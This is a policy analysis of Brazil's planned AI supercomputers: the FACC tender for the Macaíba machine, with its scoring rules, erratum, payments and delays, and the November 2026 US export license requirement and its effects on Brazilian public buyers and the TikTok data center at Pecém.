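"The strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country," the government said in the August statement quoted by Ayres. This is the clearest official explanation for buying from both the United States and China. The reasoning applies to a US export ban, but also to a sudden price increase, a supplier's failure or a dispute with China.

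Lula's remarks are similarly broad. On August 20 he said the Chinese project would help Brazil avoid technological dependence on one country, which Folha plausibly interpreted as the United States. The next day, in Belo Horizonte, he said Brazil would not depend on either China or the United States for AI, and that it needed more mathematicians and engineers. Santos emphasized a different kind of dependence, telling the audience in Macaíba that 60 percent of Brazil's data processing took place abroad and that the new supercomputer would allow the country to do this work at home. A supercomputer built with Nvidia chips could solve that problem without changing Brazil's dependence on American suppliers.

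The claim that Brazil split its purchases to protect itself from US export controls is therefore an inference by commentators. Ayres wrote more cautiously that the split underscored Brazil's effort to manage its relations with both powers. The stronger claim is believable because officials would have had good reason to worry about future restrictions, even though none applied to ordinary Brazilian buyers in August. The 2025 version of Brazil's AI plan had warned of "technological curtailment", Trump had imposed tariffs over a Brazilian court case, and press reports in March 2026 described a draft US rule that would have restored licensing for most countries.

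Other motives were at least as visible. The government wanted technology transfer, and China was already Brazil's largest trading partner. Lula was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, who promised closer ties with Trump, so an AI package based on national autonomy suited his campaign. Lula has since won, so the two-supplier policy is more likely to continue.

Price is harder to assess. Folha reports that Tencent, another Chinese company, charges $24 to store a terabyte of data in Brazil, while Amazon charges $40.50. But Huawei charges $34.10, slightly more than Microsoft's $32.60. Storage prices are a poor guide to the cost of thousands of AI chips, and these prices are not evidence that Brazil chose Huawei simply because it was cheap.

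## Brazil's tender for a one-billion-real AI supercomputer

Public Selection 27/2026 is the tender for the AI supercomputer in Macaíba, the one of Brazil's two planned projects that officials expect to use Nvidia chips. It is valued at an estimated R$959 million, or about $185 million. The organizers have postponed the opening of bids twice, and no new date was known by early December. President Lula's re-election in October makes the purchase more likely to go ahead, but the machine is unlikely to be running before March 2028.

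### What Brazil wants to buy

According to Queiroz, the money comes from the science fund FNDCT through the innovation agency Finep, under a R$960 million agreement that runs until August 2030. The buyer is FACC, a private foundation that supports LNCC. Such foundations have their own purchasing rules, and FACC has added safeguards from Brazil's general procurement law.

The site is the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte's technology park. Lula said that other states had competed for the machine and that he chose Rio Grande do Norte because of regional inequality, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). The state is also the country's leading producer of wind power. The park would not own the computer, and the draft contract still has blanks where it should identify the agreements on using the site.

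FACC's *Termo de Referência* (2026), signed on August 19, contains the original specification:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Power | No more than 3 megawatts for chips, storage and network |
| AI chips | Must handle 16-bit numbers; 4-bit and 64-bit are desirable |
| Links | At least 1 terabyte per second between chips in a node and 400 gigabits per second between nodes |
| Storage | 20 petabytes of fast flash memory and 30 petabytes of slower storage |
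| Support | Five years, with 97 percent of computing capacity available and a full-time engineer in Brazil |
| Training | 320 hours for 40 engineers, and shorter courses for 1,000 AI specialists over three years |

The tender requires less training than the government promised. Science Minister Luciana Santos said the day after the signing that the tender would provide for training 5,000 Brazilians in five years, Vilela reported.

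Nvidia is the clear favorite to supply the processors, but other companies could also qualify. FACC accepts any type of processor that can do the work. However, its software list names more than ten Nvidia products as examples, including the CUDA toolkit, usually followed by "or equivalent". A company offering AMD chips would have to prove that its substitutes work as well, or FACC would disqualify it. Costas (2026), in *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras*, repeats local media reports that only Nvidia can meet the requirements, which overstates the restriction.

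### What 7,200 petaflops could mean

The government announced a speed of 7,200 petaflops without giving a number format, and FACC's terms contain no petaflop figure at all. The power limit helps narrow the possibilities. A server with eight Nvidia B200s draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At the B200's theoretical speeds without sparsity, the announced figure would require:

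| Number format | B200s needed | Maximum power | Within 3 megawatts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 180,000 | 322 megawatts | No |
| 16-bit | 3,200 | 5.7 megawatts | No |
| 8-bit | 1,600 | 2.9 megawatts | Barely |
| 4-bit | 800 | 1.4 megawatts | Yes |

The 8-bit reading, which implies 1,600 chips, is the best guess because it fits the budget better, though a supplier delivering in 2028 might offer newer chips that do more calculations per watt. The budget works out to about $116,000 per chip for 1,600 chips and $231,000 for 800. Even the lower figure is more than twice what Brazil and Chile have budgeted or paid for each H100-generation chip and its server. B200s cost more, and the price in this tender also covers a great deal of storage, import taxes and five years of support, but $231,000 per chip still looks too high. If officials assumed sparsity, the machine could be half the size.

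Vilela compares the new machine's 7,200 petaflops with 27 for Santos Dumont, which makes it look 267 times as fast. But the 27 petaflops are almost certainly 64-bit. If the 7,200 are 8-bit, the new machine would be equivalent to about 3,600 H100s, while the recent Santos Dumont upgrade added the equivalent of roughly 430. An eight- or ninefold increase would still transform what Brazilian academics could do.

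### Would it be in the world's top ten?

Santos said the machine would be among the ten most powerful in the world. It would fall far short of the top ten on the TOP500 list, which ranks computers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The 1,600 B200s would have a theoretical 64-bit speed of about 64 petaflops, while the tenth-fastest machine in June 2025, Italy's Leonardo, was measured at 241. The new computer might not be the fastest in Brazil on that test, because Petrobras already has one measured at a little over 70 petaflops.

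Lusa reports a narrower version of the claim, that the machine would rank in the top ten for AI processing capacity. This is a fairer standard for a machine built to train language models, but the claim still looks wrong. MareNostrum 5, which has been running since 2023, has H100s that together do almost 8,900 petaflops at 8 bits. The machine in Macaíba would be smaller and open about four years later. Commercial clusters are far larger still. BIS expected clusters of a certain size to be a year behind the largest ones in 2027, and Brazil's machine would be around 1 percent of that size.

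Even the 16-bit reading, which is hard to fit within the power limit, would give only about 7,300 H100-equivalents, roughly a sixth of El Capitan's total. Brazil might make the top ten in some category, such as publicly owned computers built mainly for AI, but the government has not named one. FACC's original terms do not require the supplier to reach any ranking.

### How FACC would score the bids

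Under the original terms, the technical score was worth 70 percent of the total and the price 30 percent. FACC divided the technical score among eight criteria:

| Criterion | Share of technical score |
|---|---|
| Training a language model from the start | 20% |
| Further training of an existing model | 15% |
| Running models at full capacity | 15% |
| Answering users within a time limit | 10% |
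| Energy efficiency | 10% |
| Storage speed | 10% |
| Expert mentoring for Brazilian staff | 5% |
| Time to deliver and commission the machine | 15% |

The best bidder on each criterion gets full marks and the others get a proportional share. If one machine trains the test model in 20 minutes and another takes 25, the faster one scores 100 percent and the slower one 80.

Most of the speed results come from MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests. FACC sets no minimum for them and says that doing so is not the purpose of the document, so the size of the machine depends on competition. A company bidding alone would get full marks however slow its computer was. It would have to reproduce its results after installation, which discourages exaggeration, but Brazil could still end up with much less than 7,200 petaflops. A minimum would have protected the government better, particularly if the only serious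 offer is for Nvidia-based systems from one manufacturer.

The main training test is also rather easy for such an expensive machine. It uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on a single chip. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters puts far more strain on the links between chips. Bidders must also run the 405-billion-parameter version, but only to generate answers.

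Delivery time has a 15 percent share, but a harsh cutoff makes it matter more than that. A bidder who promises to finish in 360 days can earn up to 10.5 points of the overall total, while one who needs 361 days gets none, which rewards optimistic promises.

FACC then issued an erratum that kept 70 percent of the score for technical quality, gave 20 percent to production in Brazil and cut the share for price to 10 percent. The change could affect the outcome if, for example, one company offered a faster, cheaper imported machine and another offered servers assembled in Brazil. This example assumes that local production earns all 20 points and imported equipment earns none, because the erratum is unclear about how to award them.

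| | Imported machine | Machine assembled in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score | 95 | 85 |
| Price | R$800 million | R$950 million |
| Price score | 100 | 84.2 |
| **Total under original rules** | 66.5 + 30 = **96.5** | 59.5 + 25.3 = **84.8** |
| **Total after erratum** | 66.5 + 0 + 10 = **76.5** | 59.5 + 20 + 8.4 = **87.9** |

The erratum reverses the result, and the government pays R$150 million more for a slower machine. The importer could not win by cutting its price further, because it already has the full 10 points for price and its rival has 79.5 points before price is counted. At equal prices, the importer would need a technical lead of about 29 points to overcome the preference for local production.

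If the company with the faster machine also assembled it in Brazil, that company would win by 96.5 to 87.9. The change therefore gives foreign manufacturers a strong reason to use a Brazilian factory. It may not cost much if several of them already have one, but it would be expensive if only one serious bidder qualified, because that bidder would have little reason to offer a low price.

The erratum left other problems. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) points out that parts of the original tender still gave price a 30 percent weight. The new technical table has nine criteria, and the first six are listed in a note as 80 percent of the score, although they add up to 75. In the original terms, FACC also promised extra points under criterion 8 to companies that shared old server designs, but criterion 8 is delivery time. A losing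 company could use these contradictions to challenge the result, so FACC had good reason to fix them before opening any bids.

### What counts as made in Brazil

To show local production, a bidder would need official documents showing that a named factory makes very large servers under the Basic Production Process (PPB, its Portuguese initials). The PPB is a list of manufacturing steps that the federal government sets for each type of product. Companies that carry out those steps in Brazil can qualify for tax benefits.

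The test can bring work to Brazilian factories, but it does not require Brazilian AI chips. A company could still qualify if it imported finished Nvidia processors and put them into servers in Brazil, as Positivo did for Pégaso. Factory workers would learn to assemble and test servers, but Nvidia would still decide who gets its chips and write much of the low-level software, and US export controls would still apply.

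FACC's other conditions do more to give Brazil control over the finished machine. The supplier needs permission to send data about users or their work outside, and it needs the buyer's approval to install remote updates. Brazil must receive a permanent license for the essential software. Any AI model trained on the machine must be exportable in an open format and able to run elsewhere, and FACC would reject a system that failed this test. These conditions are sensible protections against supplier lock-in, but they would not help Brazil get replacement chips if the US government stopped the supply.

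Queiroz reports that FACC also banned companies from bidding together as consortia. This makes one company responsible for the whole project, but it could keep out a Brazilian server maker that wanted to bid jointly with a foreign specialist. That would work against the new preference for local production, although a foreign company may still be able to hire a Brazilian manufacturer as a subcontractor.

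### Payments, guarantees and early access

The supplier would receive three equal payments of R$319.7 million:

1. when it signs the contract
2. after final acceptance of the machine, at least 30 days after it passes the main tests
3. twelve months after final acceptance

FACC would therefore pay a third of the money before the machine arrived. Queiroz reports that the supplier would first have to provide a guarantee for the full amount of this advance, which limits FACC's risk if the supplier fails to deliver. The supplier also faces a risk, because FACC could suspend payments if Finep stopped funding the project.

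A separate guarantee covers the supplier's performance of the contract, but its size is unclear. One clause in the original terms requires at least 10 percent of the contract value, or R$95.9 million. The next clause requires 5 percent, or R$48 million, and describes this as part of the same guarantee. The draft contract also sets it at 5 percent. The supplier would have to keep the guarantee in place for at least five years after final acceptance, so the difference would affect its costs and probably its price.

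Before the machine is ready, the supplier must also provide computing power equal to at least 5 percent of the final capacity. If the winning design had 1,600 B200s, that would mean 80 of them, or about 180 H100-equivalents. Brazilian teams could use them to start building language models, so they would have work ready when the full machine opened.

FACC originally allowed 90 days to provide this capacity. The erratum extended the period to 180 days and allowed the supplier to use a cloud service or a computer at its own or a partner's site. Queiroz notes that the documents do not clearly require the equipment to be in Brazil. This would matter little for training on public text but more for confidential government data. The omission is also odd because Santos promoted the project as a way to process Brazilian data in Brazil.

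### Delays and the earliest delivery

FACC first planned to open the bids on October 8, then moved the opening to November 4. On October 29 it suspended the tender to consolidate the technical specifications. Companies must have 35 working days to prepare bids after FACC publishes the new version. There was no sign of that version by early December.

The delivery deadline is also unclear. The scoring table allows 520 days for delivery and commissioning together, with 360 days as the preferred maximum. Another section of the terms applies the 520 days to delivery alone and asks for a separate commissioning schedule. Counting both stages within the limit gives these possible timetables:

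| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| FACC publishes new rules | December 7, 2026 | March 1, 2027 |
| Bids open after 35 working days | Late January 2027 | Late April 2027 |
| FACC signs contract | End of March 2027 | Late August 2027 |
| Machine is ready | Late March 2028, after 360 days | Late January 2029, after 520 days |

The fast case allows only two months to compare the bids, hear appeals and sign a contract. Neither case includes time for getting the US license that Brazil has needed since November, or for delays in preparing the building and its power supply.

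In August, the government still hoped to start operations at the end of 2027. A supplier that signed in March would have about nine months to deliver and commission everything. A supplier might manage this, and bidders earn points for promising it. But the much smaller Santos Dumont upgrade took more than 15 months from the agreement to the announcement of its completion. At that pace, the new machine would be ready in July 2028. The early-access computers could be available by late September 2027, so the government might be able to announce a start on time even without the supercomputer.

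The funding agreement leaves some room for further delay. If the supplier took the full 520 days and received its last payment about 13 months after finishing, FACC would have to sign by roughly February 2028 for that payment to arrive before the agreement expires. The government could extend the agreement, but it would be better not to depend on an extension.

### The effect of the election

The October postponements moved the supplier's selection past the presidential election. Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on October 4 with about 47 percent of the vote to Lula's 45. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned two days later that the next president could undo the project. According to Queiroz, Bolsonaro's program was unclear about what he would do with the purchase. Queiroz also found nothing in the tender documents showing that FACC had changed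 the date for electoral reasons.

Lula won the October 25 run-off with 51.79 percent of the valid votes to Flavio Bolsonaro's 48.21 percent, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). His new term begins on January 5, 2027. Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, after a late extension of voting hours and chaos at some polling places, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

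Lula's victory removes the most obvious political threat to the tender. Suppliers can expect the same president to be in office when they sign and when they deliver, which matters for a contract with five years of support. But the machine depends on several years of public money, and Lula will have to work with a conservative Congress. The contradictions in FACC's documents also remain unresolved.

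In August, Lula tied the project to competition with the leading AI powers, saying Brazil would enter the AI market and wanted to show that it was as capable as the Americans and the Chinese. He is not known to have spoken about the supercomputer since the election. In his victory speech, he called for stronger regulation of digital platforms and said Brazil had defeated foreign interference through them. He also insisted that the country was no one's "backyard", a word Latin American politicians have long used to criticize US influence in the region. Xinhua's account does not mention him naming Washington, but the speech gives little reason to expect him to soften his position toward the US government, which must now approve the export of American chips to Brazil.

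## The November 2026 US license requirement for Brazil

Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil or to transfer them to a new user there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the same requirement on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but not on Mexico, Chile or Colombia. American companies with operations in Brazil are exempt if BIS receives reports on their chips, so the requirement mainly affects Brazilian buyers, including the national laboratory LNCC. BIS has not explained why it chose Brazil.

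### What needs a license

The requirement is part of a longer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once, but the agency is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and can amend it later. Because of a recent executive order, the text uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", but it covers the same kinds of chips.

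The license requirement covers chips and computers under classifications 3A090 and 4A090, some products listed elsewhere that contain such chips, and related software and technology. This includes every recent Nvidia data center chip that Brazil, Mexico or Chile has bought or considered. It also includes AMD's competing chips, so choosing AMD over Nvidia would not avoid the requirement. Ordinary processors and storage are not covered.

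The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, so an H100 made in Taiwan and built into a server in France also needs a license to enter Brazil.

The rule has few exceptions that would help a Brazilian public buyer:

| Possible exception | Would it help a Brazilian ministry or university? |
|---|---|
| Buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | No |
| Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year | No, this belonged to the 2025 rule that BIS has now removed |
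| Chips imported by a manufacturer for production | Possibly for a Brazilian server factory, but not for its customer |
| Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect | Only for 30 days, and under certain conditions |

For other sales, BIS must decide whether to approve each transaction. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the license requirement is not an embargo, but that Washington will decide according to its own view of national security and foreign policy. It is unclear how readily BIS will approve sales to public laboratories. US regulations generally require a decision within 90days, though time spent waiting for more information may not count toward that limit.

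The same document formally removes most of the January 2025 diffusion rule, including the worldwide license requirement, the national quotas that depended on it and the control on AI model weights. But BIS can add countries to the new list, and the commerce secretary only has to consult the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser to do so.

The rule could also affect Brazil's plan to design its own AI chips. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a controlled AI chip unless the designer can show otherwise. BIS has now given designers fewer ways to do so if they are in countries that need a license for AI chips, including Brazil. A Brazilian institute might therefore need US approval to import a chip that it designed itself but had manufactured in Taiwan. The RISC-V project in Campinas is probably years from that point, and a chip made with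 an older process might not be affected.

### The worldwide control on data centers

BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they cannot buy. It had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to US export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Brazil, even though sending the same chips to China required a license.

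Under the new control, a seller needs a license for chips that it knows will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Based on each chip's TPP, the threshold is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. BIS reviews these license applications case by case.

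Morrison Foerster explains that an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among several buildings if it runs them as one system. The control also applies if a data center takes on large Chinese customers after its chips arrive. Centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The firm thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged.

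The data center control exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos a social network shows or which products an online shop suggests. BIS considers these less dangerous than general AI models. The only exemption BIS describes for the country requirement is the one for American companies, so a shipment to Brazil may be exempt from the data center control and still need a license under the country requirement.

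### Four buyers in Brazil

The effect on a project depends mostly on who owns the chips and who uses them:

| Project | License because the chips go to Brazil? | License under the data center control? |
|---|---|---|
| LNCC's new machine in Macaíba | Yes | Only if Chinese companies use about a fifth of it or more |
| More chips for Santos Dumont | Yes, even for a small order | Not at its present size |
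| An American cloud company's data center in São Paulo | No, but BIS must receive reports | Only if Chinese customers use more than 12 million TPP |
| The data center for TikTok at Pecém | Yes, unless a US-owned company receives the chips | Probably, unless the chips run only recommender systems |

The Macaíba machine would probably have about 1,600 B200s, or 58 million TPP. FACC, which is buying it for LNCC, has no American parent, so the supplier will need a license wherever it builds the servers. Assembly in Brazil, which the tender now rewards, could add a step. A Brazilian factory might be able to import the chips under the manufacturing exception, but passing the finished servers to FACC would be a transfer to a new user, which would need approval. Using an American-owned factory in Brazil would probably not remove the license requirement, because the exemption depends on who finally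 receives or uses the chips.

The license need not delay the machine much. A supplier that applied as soon as it signed the contract could build the rest of the system while it waited. Refusal would be far more serious, because FACC plans to pay a third of the price at signing. The guarantee on this advance should protect FACC if the supplier fails to deliver, but the supplier could argue that a refusal by the US government was not its fault. FACC suspended the tender before BIS issued the rule and has yet to publish new terms, so it can still specify who would bear that loss, or make payment depend on the license.

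LNCC might also get its early-access computers more easily than the supercomputer itself, because FACC lets the supplier provide them through a cloud service. If an American company owned the chips and LNCC only rented time on them, the company would presumably count as the user, and the exemption would apply.

Once the machine is running, LNCC will have to track its customers. The government wants companies to use it, and a Chinese company could use up to about 333 of its 1,600 chips before the data center control applied. The limit would matter if, for example, iFlytek wanted to train a large Portuguese model in Macaíba before the Rio de Janeiro computer was ready. Because iFlytek is on the US Entity List, even use below the limit could create legal problems.

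LNCC's supplier, Eviden, would also need a license to expand Santos Dumont, because sending, say, 100 more H100s from its French factory to Petrópolis would be a re-export to Brazil. Replacing a broken chip might be easier, since US regulations have long had an exception for one-for-one replacement parts, but it is unclear whether Eviden could use that exception for these chips.

The chips already in Petrópolis can stay in use there. But the requirement also covers transfers within Brazil, so LNCC might need approval to give an old four-GPU server to a university in Campinas. Letting the university's researchers log in remotely would not raise this problem, which makes one shared machine slightly more attractive than giving used equipment to other institutions.

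An American cloud company could install 50,000 H100s in São Paulo, more than Brazil's national limit under the old rule, without a license for the country. Queiroz says BIS requires monthly reports that identify the equipment, its processing power, the quantities and the parties involved. The exemption seems to depend on who owns the chips rather than who owns the building, so an American company could probably put its own servers in a Brazilian company's data center. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a Brazilian landlord that bought the chips and leased them to an American customer.

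### TikTok's data center at Pecém

The largest known project that the rule could affect is a data center for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The Brazilian company Omnia is building it at the port complex of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará. It would have a capacity of 300 megawatts and be ByteDance's largest data center outside China, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *Financiamento bilionário de data center do TikTok no CE atrasa após restrição* (Ximenes, 2026).

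ByteDance has said the site will support TikTok in markets other than the United States, Europe, China and Brazil, and that it is not building the site to train AI. If that is right, much of the equipment may be ordinary servers that store and deliver videos. The site would still need very few AI chips to reach the threshold. With their servers and cooling, 760 H100s would use a little over 1 megawatt, less than 0.5% of the site's capacity.

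Three separate license requirements could apply:

| Reason for the license | When it would apply at Pecém |
|---|---|
| The chips are going to Brazil | If Omnia or ByteDance receives them |
| The buyer has a Chinese parent, a requirement since 2023 | If ByteDance or one of its subsidiaries receives them |
| A Chinese company will use more than 12 million TPP | If ByteDance uses them for anything other than recommender systems |

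Ximenes reports that ByteDance might avoid the restrictions through an exemption for cheaper technology of the kind social networks use. This seems to loosely describe the recommender exemption, which depends on the chips' purpose, not their price. Choosing videos for TikTok's users is close to a textbook case of a commercial recommender system, but running a chatbot or generating videos would be harder to fit into the exemption. Even if ByteDance qualified, Omnia would still need a license as a Brazilian buyer. Machado da Costa (2026) also warns in *Exceção dos EUA não garante chips para data center do TikTok* that the exemption does not guarantee the chips.

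After BIS announced the rule, some banks that had approved their share of a $1.2 billion loan to Omnia for the project paused to reconsider the regulatory risk. The lenders had hoped to complete the loan in November. BNP Paribas, Bank of China, Citigroup, ICBC and Santander were among the banks that had begun offering parts of it to other lenders around September. Machado da Costa reports that the restrictions have also affected a $480 million ByteDance-linked financing in Asia.

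The Pecém loan is delayed, not canceled, and InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026) reports that construction continues. Experts quoted by Bloomberg expect the rule to complicate Chinese investment in Brazilian data centers but not make it impossible, since Nvidia and other sellers can still apply for licenses. The project also faces opposition within Brazil, where four civil society groups asked in September for an immediate halt to the work (Fischer, 2026, *Entidades pedem paralisação imediata das obras do data center do TikTok*). Although the project is private, the loan is the clearest documented case so far of US chip policy slowing a project in any of the four countries.

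### American owners and Brazilian owners

If LNCC and an American cloud company each wanted 1,600 B200s for sites in Brazil, LNCC's supplier would have to apply to BIS for a license, while the American company's supplier would have to send BIS a report. Both buyers might rent the chips to the same universities. Queiroz adds that the country requirement treats public and private Brazilian buyers alike, so a federal laboratory has no advantage over an unknown startup.

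BIS has a practical reason for the difference, because it can investigate and punish a company based in the United States far more easily than one in Brazil. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of risk. LNCC runs a well-known scientific computer in a single building, where the disappearance of several hundred chips would be hard to hide. BIS could have offered public laboratories a similar exemption in return for monthly reports and inspections.

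The rule's effect on Brazil depends on how BIS uses its power. An American cloud company will have a small advantage if BIS approves applications from public bodies within a few weeks, and a much larger one if applications take many months or BIS attaches conditions, such as limits on who may use the machine. The company could also promise a Brazilian ministry a delivery date with more confidence than LNCC could. The rule therefore gives the ministry another reason to rent from an American company, even if the government wants to own its computers.

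Queiroz points to a conflict with Redata, Brazil's program of incentives to attract investment in data centers. An American investor can use the incentives without the licensing risk that a Brazilian competitor faces. Brazil could therefore end up with more computing power on its territory but a smaller share of it under Brazilian ownership.

The new rule is not simply a stricter version of Tier 2, the middle group in the January 2025 rule. It treats small buyers more harshly but sets no upper limit:

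| | Tier 2 in the January 2025 rule | Brazil since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s for a university | No license | License |
| 1,600 B200s for LNCC | License, normally granted while the national quota lasted | License, with no quota to count on |
| National limit | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | None |
| American cloud companies | Needed approved status, with a limit for each country | Exempt from the country requirement, with reporting |
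| Mexico, Chile and Colombia | Same limits as Brazil | No country requirement |

With a quota, a government knew how much it could expect to buy, and the Macaíba machine would have fit easily within Brazil's. BIS can now approve a much larger machine than the quota allowed, or refuse a much smaller one. The old quota would have been better for a public buyer that can afford only a few thousand chips. But BIS never enforced it, so in November Brazil went from having no license requirement to having one that covers even small orders.

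### What Mexico, Chile and Colombia can buy

The repeal leaves Mexico, Chile and Colombia roughly where they were in 2024, but with more legal certainty than they had after May 2025. BIS again requires licenses for the countries it covered before the diffusion rule and has added only the five new ones. An ordinary public buyer in Mexico, Chile or Colombia can order any number of H100s, B200s or equivalent AMD chips without a US license.

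Mexico could therefore buy all 14,480 GPUs for Coatlicue at once, and the University of Tarapacá could buy its machine for Arica through a local reseller. Colombia could equip public data centers without first reserving part of a national quota. None of them could pass the chips on to a Brazilian university without a license, because that would be a re-export. A server factory in Mexico would also need a license to sell directly to LNCC.

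The worldwide controls on Chinese buyers and users still apply. They could affect Coatlicue because the Mexican government plans to sell computing services to companies. If Coatlicue has 14,480 H100-class chips, the threshold of 12 million TPP would be about 5 percent of its computing power.

### Why BIS listed Brazil

BIS gives only a general reason for the requirement. It says in one passage that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and in another that the risk is "unacceptable". Queiroz notes that BIS names no Brazilian company and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. He reads the listing as preventive, which is fair, since BIS can require a license before any violation is proven. But BIS has not shown why Brazil is riskier than Mexico, which assembles many AI servers.

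The license requirement is easier to explain for the other four countries, because American concern about chip smuggling has centered on Southeast Asia for years. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That May, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Whether or not he was right, the Singapore case provides no evidence about Brazil.

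The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) calls the Pecém data center the most likely explanation for the license requirement. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because the rule is mainly about Chinese companies using American chips in other countries, and Pecém would be ByteDance's largest site outside China. Souza's undated column *Data center no Brasil* also uses Pecém to argue that the rule is aimed at the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

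Listing Brazil closes a possible gap in the controls on chips for ByteDance. BIS could already control those chips without listing Brazil, because the data center control applies everywhere and a Chinese-owned buyer already needed a license. But these requirements might not apply if Omnia bought the chips and ByteDance used them only to recommend videos. The country requirement lets BIS examine that sale anyway. Pecém is therefore a better explanation for the listing than it first appears, though no American official is known to have confirmed it.

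Brazil's partnership with Huawei, announced three months earlier, is another possible reason. The license requirement does not stop Huawei from supplying its own chips and might make its offer more attractive, so it would make more sense as a way to gain leverage over the project or to keep Huawei's engineers away from American chips. There is no direct evidence for either motive.

The wider dispute between the two governments, which had already led to the 2025 tariffs, may also have contributed to the rule. Galão (2026), in *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*, places the rule alongside American pressure on Brazilian farm exports. BIS issued the rule three weeks after Lula's re-election. But it is poorly suited to punishing Lula, since it also covers four Asian countries and leaves American investors in Brazil free to expand.

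Events in Washington explain the date better than anything in Brazil. Trump was due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, within days, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced growing criticism of his handling of chip exports to China. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) reports that the measure gained momentum after Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. This suggests that the decision came from above the Commerce Department, but it does not show who added Brazil to the list.

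The evidence suggests that Pecém was the most likely specific concern, against a background of general worry about China. The Huawei project and the political quarrel are weaker explanations, but they may have made officials less inclined to leave Brazil off the list.

### Brazil's response

The government's first response was to assess the impact of the requirement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), published on November 17. Lula has been re-elected, so Brazil does not have to wait for a new government to settle its position. It is unclear whether he will ask Washington to remove Brazil from the list, seek an exemption for public laboratories or leave suppliers to apply for licenses one at a time.

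So far, the private-sector response has come mostly from companies with money at stake in Pecém. Brazilian data center companies that hoped to rent chips to foreign customers have the most to lose, because they face the license requirement for Brazil and must also investigate who owns those customers.

Commentators have used the rule to criticize Brazil's own choices. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, argues that the country knew its vulnerabilities but did not protect itself against them. The criticism is partly fair, since Brazil had warned of such a risk in its own AI plan 17 months earlier. But no Brazilian program could have produced a substitute for Nvidia's chips in that time. The government could more realistically have bought the first machine sooner, before it needed a license.

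American supporters of the rule have paid little attention to its effect on Brazil. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised it for closing loopholes that China had used for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Brazil may have trouble winning an exemption if Congress sees the matter only as a contest with China.

Brazil can submit comments on the rule until January 19. It could ask BIS to treat public research computers like American-owned ones, and offer reports on their chips and users in return. This might not be enough, since Malaysia was listed despite its permit system. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. Brazil therefore has a reason to show that it can supervise Pecém, even if its main concern is the machine in Macaíba.
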